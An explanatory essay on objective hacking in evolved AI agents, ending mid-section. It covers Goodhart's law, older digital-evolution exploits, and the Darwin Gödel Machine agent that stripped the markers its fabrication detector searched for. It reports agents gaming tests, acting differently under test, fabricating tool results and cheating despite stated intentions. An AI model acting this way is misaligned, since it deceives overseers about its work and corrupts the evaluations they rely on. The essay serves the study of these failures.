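# Objective hacking in evolved agents: when benchmark scores rise and trustworthiness does not

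## What objective hacking is and why selection produces it

Objective hacking is a failure of automated search in which the winning solution satisfies the scoring rule without solving the problem the rule was meant to measure. In such a search, a program generates many candidate solutions, scores each by a fixed rule, and builds on those that score well. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gave the failure this name after one of the study's AI agents removed the markers that its scoring function checked for.

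Objective hacking matters because developers now use this kind of search to improve AI agents. They want the resulting agents to be trustworthy, here meaning safe, honest and competent whether or not anyone is scoring them, but the search can select only on behavior that is scored.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A large language model receives text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so surrounding software, called a scaffold, does this for it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the scaffold gathers incoming information, such as emails and files, into a form the model can use, and how it picks the commands out of the model's output and executes them. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, searches the program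 for the cause, edits a file, runs the tests, and repeats this until the bug seems fixed.

The scaffold also holds the model's standing instructions and the plan of work, such as how many attempts to make or whether a second model reviews the result. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, rates the search strategy around the model as highly as the model itself, so changing only the scaffold can be worthwhile for a developer.

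A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-bench, which many of the searches in this field use, gives an agent a body of code and a description of a problem. The agent changes the code, and tests determine whether the change counts as a solution. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Developers care about skill at software work in general, and they use the score as a proxy for it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the property they want.

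### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search repeatedly makes variants, scores them and chooses which to vary next. One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents, shows how this works.

The program starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The program then scores the child on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, and on fifty more if it passes. It scores the most promising children on 200 tasks in all. The program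 adds a child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues ran this cycle 80 times.

This design keeps a mediocre child agent because one of its descendants may turn out well. It uses the score instead to choose parents and, at the end, the best agent. The variation also differs from biological mutation, because a language model writes each change after studying where the parent lost points.

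Several groups have since built on the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces a line from it to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the success of all its descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the loop beyond coding and lets agents rewrite the procedure by which they produce their successors. All of these designs keep the scoring rule fixed and outside the loop, which *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) identifies as the feature that exposes them to hacking.

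Reinforcement learning, the more familiar way to improve an AI system by trial and error, trains the system to act so as to collect the most reward over time. In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a household robot earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In a language model, reinforcement learning makes small adjustments to the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Evolution of scaffolds leaves the weights alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, used frozen models throughout and changed only the code around them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights, whereas changes to text are discrete and reversible. An engineer can also read an evolved scaffold line by line.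 But both methods move towards whatever scores well, and the theory of how scores fail applies to both.

### Neighbouring terms

Zhang and colleagues define objective hacking as optimising for a predefined, quantifiable objective instead of fulfilling the spirit of the task. They compare it to reward hacking, the term for the same failure in reinforcement learning and the more common name for it in general. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that wider term for any behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

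Papers use "reward hacking" and related terms differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward signal or the evaluation machinery, such as a set of tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the terms by timing, using "reward hacking" for exploits in training and "specification gaming" for exploits in deployment. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by what the designers got wrong, whether the reward or the limits of the environment. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives. Objective hacking in an evolved agent does not fit the division by timing well, because the exploit enters during the search, as a change to the scaffold, and then remains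 in the agent wherever it runs.

All these definitions depend on knowing what the task was for. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, describes an agent that looks up an existing proof. This is ordinary research if the user needs the proof, but cheating if the user is assessing whether the agent can find one unaided. The wording of a task can also greatly change the measured rate of cheating. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to ask agents to show their chess ability with other players, the rate of cheating fell sharply. Some of the behavior counted as cheating under the earlier wording was probably a fair reading of the instruction.

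### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This kind of hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down when the authorities start using it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, some universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

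Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that people had lumped together as Goodhart's law. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric, and consider selection that keeps only the cases where M exceeds some threshold. They describe evolutionary selection, where each generation depends on what survived from the last, as an important form of the same pressure.

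The regressional variant comes from noise. If M equals G plus random error, selecting the highest M favors both high G and lucky error, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Coding agents show it too, because a language model's answers vary between runs. An agent may solve six out of ten tasks on one attempt and four on another, so the top scorer among a hundred such agents was probably lucky. Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest candidates on more tasks to get more accurate scores. Longer tests reduce the error, but Manheim and Garrabrant regard some divergence as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

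In the extremal variant, the relation between M and G holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it, where selection leads. Suppose that, among ordinary agents, those that finish in fewer steps are more competent. A search that rewards finishing in fewer steps will at first find better agents, but later it will find agents that have stopped checking their work. *Embedded Agency* treats this as harder to anticipate than plain noise because the change can be sharp, with no sign of it in the earlier data.

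Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model, trained to predict how people would rate an answer, may learn to score longer answers higher. Selection by that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the more direct example of a teacher who raises students' grades by altering them, without the students learning anything. An agent that can write to the file holding its own test results can likewise raise its score without improving.

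The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goal. The standard example, possibly a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. An agent that tailors its work to whoever grades it is another example. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but models are now capable of them. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned and to game a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers.

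The variants often occur together, and an evolved agent can be hard to classify. A change that corrupts the score may come from a model that has inferred how the scoring works, or from an edit that happened to break something useful.

### When a proxy can be hacked at all

Goodhart's law describes a tendency. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked a mathematical question: for which pairs of true reward and proxy could an improvement on the proxy ever reduce the true reward?

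Their setting is reinforcement learning. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy may choose at random with fixed probabilities. The value J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

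J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. The definition does not depend on how the optimiser moves from one policy to another, so it applies to any search that tends towards higher proxy reward, including an evolutionary loop.

For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair of proxy and owner's values is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. The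 pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because cleaning the attic with probability one half scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 and is worth 1.

The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. The argument is easiest to follow if a policy may choose at random between other policies at the start and then stick with that choice. Suppose two non-constant rewards never conflict, meaning that no policy beats another under one reward and loses to it under the other. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and a random choice between them can mix the two in any proportion. Under the first reward, any third policy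 π scores the same as some mixture, say the one that follows the best policy 40% of the time. If π scored the same as the 60% mixture under the second reward, the 50% mixture would beat π under the first reward and lose to it under the second, contradicting the assumption. So π must match the same mixture under both rewards. Since this holds for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

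Narrowing the set of policies does not necessarily change the result. Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds when the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because either set still contains a continuous region of policies.

Given any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, at least one proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. An evolutionary run that produces 80 variants compares a finite set, so the theorem for unlimited sets does not establish that a given benchmark will be hacked in that run. The finite result does not show that the benchmark is safe either, because the unhackable proxy it guarantees may not be the benchmark in use, and nobody knows in advance which variants the search will produce. *SpecBench* summarises the work as a proof that almost no proxy is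 unhackable, but omits the restriction to unlimited sets of policies.

The definition's strictness also overstates the danger. It counts a pair as hackable because of behaviour with high true value and low proxy reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

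### A worked example

As a numerical example of the regressional model, suppose that a variant's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 draws lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 variants scores about 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of any score is quality. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.77, and the rest of its score is luck. If a developer could select on quality directly, the winner's true quality would average 2.51.

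In this model, the error does little harm. The winner is well above average, a larger search finds a better one, and a developer who knows the size of the error can correct for it by halving the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a very weak form of the law when the error is normally distributed.

Now suppose one variant in 1,000 contains an exploit that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. The score and quality columns below cover only searches that find no exploit.

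| Variants tried | Score of the best | True quality of the best | Chance that at least one variant has the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% |

A variant with the exploit scores around 10. The best of 1,000 ordinary variants scores 4.58, so the exploit wins almost every time it appears, and the winner's true quality is then close to that of a randomly picked variant. Selecting from ten variants nearly always yields a sound agent, but with a thousand the winner is, more often than not, an ordinary agent whose score the exploit has inflated. *On Goodhart's law* gives a similar general result, that score and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

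No variant in this example intends to cheat. Each is drawn at random, and the only rule is to keep the one with the highest score. Selection produces objective hacking as long as some variants contain exploits, even if few do, and enough variants are tried.

Real searches differ from the example in ways that mostly make the problem worse. The draws are not independent, because an agent with a high score is more likely to become a parent, and its children inherit any exploit it uses. A language model writes the changes, so they are not random either. Training may make the model less inclined to write an exploit, but it may become more inclined if it works out what the score rewards. A model's stated good intentions are a poor guide to what it will do. In one *CheatBench* episode, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein on its own as a test of its ability. After seven rejected designs, it wrote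 that using a colleague's submitted work would misrepresent what it could do, then opened the colleague's file with its next command.

### Why trustworthiness is harder to score than task success

An evaluator can check whether an agent has fixed a bug by running the program. Honesty is harder to test because it depends partly on what the agent does in situations that nobody scores, which a test cannot sample. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish capability, what a system can do if it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do. Any test of a broad propensity must assume that its results carry over to other scaffolds and situations. They criticize questionnaires given to language models without scaffolds, but the same assumptions are harder to justify in an evolutionary loop, where every round produces a new scaffold that no earlier safety test has covered.

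An agent's rate of cheating can vary widely between kinds of task, as the scores on *CheatBench* show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cheated in none of the software engineering tasks and in all of the office-work tasks, so a search that scored honesty only on software tasks would have rated it as honest. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of the nine agents tested, 11%, but still cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks. Safety benchmarks in general have a similar problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings, and that 34 of 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems.

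A failure of trustworthiness can also look exactly like a pass. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A better checker can often separate such cases when the test measures task success, but successful deception leaves nothing for the checker to find. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that a low score on their benchmark means only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it was. The evidence is mixed, though. In *CheatBench*, agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less than the others.

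Short evaluations usually miss rare failures. An agent that acts dishonestly in one task out of 1,000 will show no dishonesty in a 60-task evaluation 94% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 tasks. A search can't run that many tasks on every variant. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks with at most 200 tasks per agent. Over 200 tasks, a careful agent and an occasionally dishonest one will usually have the same safety record, so their task scores determine which becomes the parent of the next generation.

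## Evolved programs that gamed their tests before language models

Researchers in digital evolution were running into objective hacking by the 1990s. They breed computer programs by copying them with random changes and letting some copies outcompete others. When a program exploited a bug, they usually fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story at conferences, but few published what they saw. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from the people involved, who became co-authors.

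Many of the stories concern a badly chosen fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate and so decides which ones breed. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall, motionless towers. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. These were long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

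### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, a software world populated by short programs that copy themselves. Copying errors supply the mutations. Avida also feeds the programs numbers, and a program that performs a task on them, such as adding two together, runs faster and so replicates sooner. Selection happens without a fitness function, because fast replicators crowd out slow ones.

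The trouble arose during research for *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001), which showed that when mutations are frequent, selection favours the group of related organisms with the highest average replication rate, even if that group doesn't contain the fastest individual. To study robustness to mutation separately from the benefit of performing tasks, Ofria tried to stop the organisms from getting any faster. At every mutation, Avida paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Ofria cared about speed in the main environment but measured it in the test environment.

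Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, whereas the main environment supplied random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. The filter recorded them as slow and let them through, and in the main environment they replicated faster than their ancestors.

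This required no foresight. The filter removed organisms with mutations that raised their speed in both environments. A mutation that raised speed only in the main environment got past the filter, and its carriers then outbred everything else. The filter therefore selected for organisms whose speed depended on which environment they were in.

Ofria first tried giving the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. As Lehman and colleagues explain, an organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of getting past the test. If 20 such mutants arise independently, the chance that the test catches all of them is less than one in a million, and a single survivor can start a faster-replicating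 lineage.

The second remedy worked. Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This measured replication in the environment where Ofria wanted to limit it, so organisms could no longer evade the limit by recognising the inputs of a separate test. Performing tasks at random didn't help them either, because any resulting increase in speed appeared in the record. But the remedy depends on the experimenter being able to observe every organism all the time and remove an offender before it does any damage. Although Avida allows this, catching a bad action as it happens may be too late in settings where a single one does lasting harm.

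### A repair program that deleted the correct answers

GenProg, which dates from 2009, uses evolution to fix bugs in programs. A user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails because of the bug. The tests it already passes represent behaviour to preserve. GenProg makes variants of the program, runs them on the tests and breeds from those that pass the most. It uses the number of tests passed as a proxy for what the user wants, which is a program that works.

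In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) applied the method to assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. Their system copied, deleted, swapped and recombined a program's existing instructions without checking whether the result was safe to run. Since a variant might do almost anything, they ran each one inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one.

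In one experiment of this kind, the tests compared a variant's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still plainly broken. One variant had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to every variant in the population, so selection no longer favored good repairs over bad ones. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk on lessons from GenProg, describes the winning strategy as deleting the trusted output and then printing nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent also interfered with scoring, by removing the markers that its scoring function checked for.

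GenProg found several other degenerate repairs:

- A web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The five tests of normal behaviour included fetching a page. GenProg removed the POST feature altogether.
- A sorting program sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list.
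- To stop runaway programs, the researchers limited how much processor time a variant could use. GenProg produced variants that slept forever, which uses none.
- Two pieces of testing software disagreed about how to encode a program's exit status. A variant that always crashed registered as having passed.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to real repairs in the cases they describe. A sixth test was enough for the web server. The sorting program also needed more tests. Neither account includes the change that stopped the deletions, but storing the correct answers where a variant could not write to them would have worked.

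Weimer also proposed general checks for a test suite. Before relying on a test, a developer should ask whether an empty program could pass it, or one that loops forever or always crashes. These questions are easy to answer and would have exposed the flaws behind the empty list and the constant crashes. But such checks cover only the ways of cheating that someone has already thought of, and these would have missed the other three problems. A web server without POST is a working program that lacks a feature. An empty program leaves the files of correct answers in place, so it fails the comparison as it should. A program that loops forever uses processor time, so it hits the limit that the sleeping variants avoided.

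### A game player that crashed its opponents

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network evolved with a method called SANE. Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen used the same method in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go* to produce players of small-board Go without programming in any knowledge of the game. The tournament measured games won, though it was presumably meant to reward skill at five-in-a-row.

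The network used an exponential function to compute the coordinates of its next move, so it could choose squares both near and far. An input of 2 gives about 7 and an input of 12 gives about 163,000, so small changes to the network could send a move very far away. Networks evolved to open with such moves because this won many games.

The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include each new move. If a program stores every square in a grid, a move 100,000 squares away along both axes requires ten billion cells. At one byte per cell, that is ten gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. The opponents ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

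Lehman and colleagues record no change to the tournament afterwards. Limiting the distance of a move would have prevented the exploit, as would not counting crashed games as wins. It is less clear than in the other two cases that anything went wrong, because a faraway move seems legal on an infinite board and a student whose program crashes has arguably earned the loss. But the result was useless for finding out which program played best, since the same opening would have wasted a turn against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares.

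### The limits of the anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the experimenter wanted, so the collection can't show how often experiments go wrong. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common surprise in the field, but this only compares it with other surprises. The collection could make exploits look more frequent than they are, because people send in their most striking stories, or less frequent, because researchers tend to publish only the final version of an experiment, after they have fixed the exploits. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners, but note that a survey would still depend on self-reports.

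The collection also includes a suspicious result that proved genuine. Babak Hodjat, testing a system for distributed computing, found evolved solutions to a routing problem that seemed to contain too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an exploit, but when they tested the solutions on every possible input, every answer was correct. The solutions needed so few rules because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

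Some details of the stories differ between tellings. Zimmer (2005), a science journalist who interviewed Ofria for *Discover*, wrote that the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested, whereas in the 2018 account they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have defeated the filter. The successful remedy appears only in the later version; in 2005, Ofria was still saying, "I can't get them to stop adapting." For the deleted files, Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues, but that paper does not mention the incident. In it, Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that a repair could damage behaviour that no test protects, but add that this "has not been a problem in practice". The difference between the paper and the story fits the complaint that published articles leave out messy details.

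Measuring how often repairs go wrong requires a fixed set of bugs and a second way to judge the patches. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues evaluated GenProg and a similar repair tool on a public benchmark of 998 bugs. They pointed out that earlier evaluations had judged patches by the same tests the tools used to make them, so those evaluations could not distinguish a correct patch from one that broke something the tests did not cover.

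### Gaming a test without intent

A single well-understood case can settle whether gaming a test requires intent. People readily describe Ofria's organisms as if they had intentions. Ofria himself did so when he told Zimmer that the organisms were saying "Let's play dead." *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presented the case as a real example of a treacherous turn, a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in 2014. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while people are testing it and shows its real aims only once they can no longer stop it.

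Bostrom's AI does this because it realises that good behaviour will get it released. Muehlhauser's definition requires only that a system come to detect when it is being tested, hide its unwanted properties by behaving differently during tests, and show them at other times. Ofria's organisms meet Muehlhauser's definition but do not fit Bostrom's description. The Alignment Forum's linkpost of *Treacherous turns in the wild* conflates the two, warning of AI systems "realizing they're being tested" and offering the organisms as an example.

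An Avida organism is too simple to represent an experimenter, let alone what the experimenter believes. In one experiment, the ancestral organism was only 50 instructions long. Random edits produced the GenProg variant that deleted the correct answers, and it too had no representation of a grader to fool. Yet to an observer who saw only the behaviour, the Avida organism would have appeared to conceal its speed from an inspector, and the GenProg variant to destroy the evidence against it.

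On a strict definition, neither program deceived anyone. A 2017 paper on negotiating AI agents by Lewis and colleagues, quoted in a reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post, describes deceit as a skill that "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs". Lewis and colleagues concluded that their own agents had learned to deceive, because the agents feigned interest in worthless items in order to concede them later. That inference is weak. As Ofria's case shows, selection on outcomes can produce the same sort of behaviour in a program that has no hypotheses about anyone, so evidence for deception has to come from something besides the behaviour.

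Systems that game their tests may differ in how they respond to an unfamiliar one. Ofria's organisms reacted to particular numbers. When Ofria changed the numbers, the old response stopped protecting them, and a new one required further mutation and selection. A system with a general idea of what a test is could adjust immediately, without further selection. Language models may be such systems, since some of them write during a test that they suspect it is one.

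The organisms had no intent to deceive, so searching their code for hostile motives would have found nothing. Ofria's filter still failed as completely as it would have against a deliberate opponent.

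## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the markers used to score it

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, language models write the changes, whereas the mutations in Avida and GenProg were random. An edit that defeats the scoring could therefore, in principle, be deliberate. Zhang and colleagues published the code of one edit that earned an agent a perfect score for a problem it had not solved.

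### How the system edits and selects agents

The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for realistic software, so Zhang and colleagues tested rewrites on a benchmark instead.

The rule for choosing parents uses two numbers: the fraction of tasks an agent solves, α, and the number of its children that can still edit code, n. Together they give the agent a weight:

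w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be picked.

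A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and the log of a failed task, then describes one improvement for the agent to implement. Zhang and colleagues also gave o1 the benchmark's private tests, which the agent can't see while it works on a task, so o1 could have helped the agent cheat by passing on answers to write into its code. The instructions told o1 to propose only general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and code changes. The wording of those instructions probably helped. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) could use a doctored benchmark to make the system evolve insecure coding habits only after they had rewritten o1's prompt.

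### Whether the gains were real

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes are ones a human engineer might have made. The starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files, but later agents could view a range of lines and replace a single piece of text. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. The SWE-bench score reached only 23.0% when Zhang and colleagues kept just the latest working agent instead of an archive, and 39.7% when they always bred from the top scorer.

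Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents had merely adapted to their benchmark by running each agent on the other benchmark and by putting different language models into the evolved scaffolds.

| Agent evolved on | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
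| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect general skill rather than overfitting or exploiting quirks in a benchmark. This is convincing for the agent evolved on SWE-bench, because it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there, which a trick specific to SWE-bench could not explain. The evidence for the Polyglot agent is much weaker. If its SWE-bench test used 200 tasks, as the tests with other models did, its gain of 4.5 points was nine tasks, which chance alone could easily produce. Its advantage on Polyglot also nearly vanished when it ran on either Claude model.

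The Polyglot scores also show a sign of the regressional effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the best agent's lead on those 50 tasks therefore came from luck or from fitting those particular tasks.

All these figures count programs that pass tests. An agent could score well on every one and still report work it had not done, and Zhang and colleagues found their agents doing this.

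### Invented tool use

Each time an agent uses a tool, the scaffold adds the request and its result to the model's input. When that input had grown very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) tended to write both the request and the result itself as ordinary text, and no tool ran. In one example, it wrote a log of six passing tests for a change to Django, a web framework. The log gave a running time of 0.001 seconds, and the model wrote that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program.

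Sakana AI developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reports that the invented log became part of the model's input and that the model then proceeded as if its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a fix by running the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations with a new score in place of the usual benchmark score. They gave each agent only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invents tool use in one task will probably do so in others. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

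The scoring function detected made-up tool calls and results by searching the model's own text for special markers. The agent's logging code attached these markers to each real tool call and its result, so a model that made up an entry in the style of the earlier ones would copy the markers too. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers, and hid the checking functions from them while they edited their own code.

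### Nodes 96 and 114

Node 96, one of the numbered agents in the archive, achieved the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, so that the agent could better recognise invented ones, and then tried various remedies, one of which deleted invented tool use from the model's text whenever the agent determined that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a partial but honest solution. If each point was all or nothing, node 96 must have earned full marks on two tasks and one point on the third, so the detector found no invented tool use in any of them.

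Deleting the text comes close to hiding the evidence, because the model still invents the result and the deletion removes the marker too. But the deletion also stops the model from later reading the invented result and relying on it, and that reliance causes most of the harm.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second rewrote the logging code, which had recorded the tool's name, input and result as three entries, each with its own marker. The new version put all three in a single record with ordinary labels and also replaced the marker on the model's response to a tool result.

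The scoring function counted a marker in the model's text as proof of invention and the absence of markers as proof that nothing was invented. The new logging code kept markers out of the log, so the model had none to copy. It could still make up test results, but any imitation would follow the new format, which the function did not search for. Every task therefore earned the first point and qualified for the second. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how the function checked that the model used tools in every call, but a score of 2.0 means all three tasks also passed this check. They found that the agent had not solved the underlying problem, since its edit changed how it recorded tool use but not how the model behaved.

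GenProg's scoring code had the same weakness. It gave full marks when the files of correct answers were missing, so a program could score better by removing them than by doing the task.

### Evasion or tidying up

Sakana AI describes the edit as "sabotaging" the detection function, and calls for work to stop the model "attempting to cheat". The main support for this reading is the explicit instruction to leave the markers alone. The agent could also infer from that instruction that the markers mattered for something, even though it could not see the scoring function.

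The code suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the agent removed the markers in a careless clean-up. It left the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The new record keeps the tool's name, input and result, so a person reading the log loses nothing, and many programmers would prefer the new layout. Node 96's ancestors had also begun by reworking the logging, so changes of this kind were normal in the run. Because the score happened to reward missing markers, one such clean-up in 150 iterations would have been enough to produce the result.

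An agent trying to evade the check could have written the same comment, so the comment can't show whether the agent was evading the check or tidying up. But tidying up is the explanation that needs fewer assumptions, because it doesn't require the model to have worked out a scoring rule it had never seen. The agent broke a clear instruction under either explanation, so tidying up doesn't excuse it.

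The proposal that o1 wrote for this edit could show whether the aim was cleaner code or a higher score. Zhang and colleagues do not quote it in the paper, but it may be in the model output that their code repository links to. Repeating the run with markers that did not affect the score would be even more informative. If o1 and the agents proposed removing those markers just as often, there would be little reason to suspect evasion.

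Selection favours the edit whether the model removed the markers carelessly or to beat the check. The motive matters more when choosing a fix. Moving the logging code out of the agent's reach would solve the problem if the model was careless, but a model trying to beat the check might look for another way around it.

### Hiding the checking code

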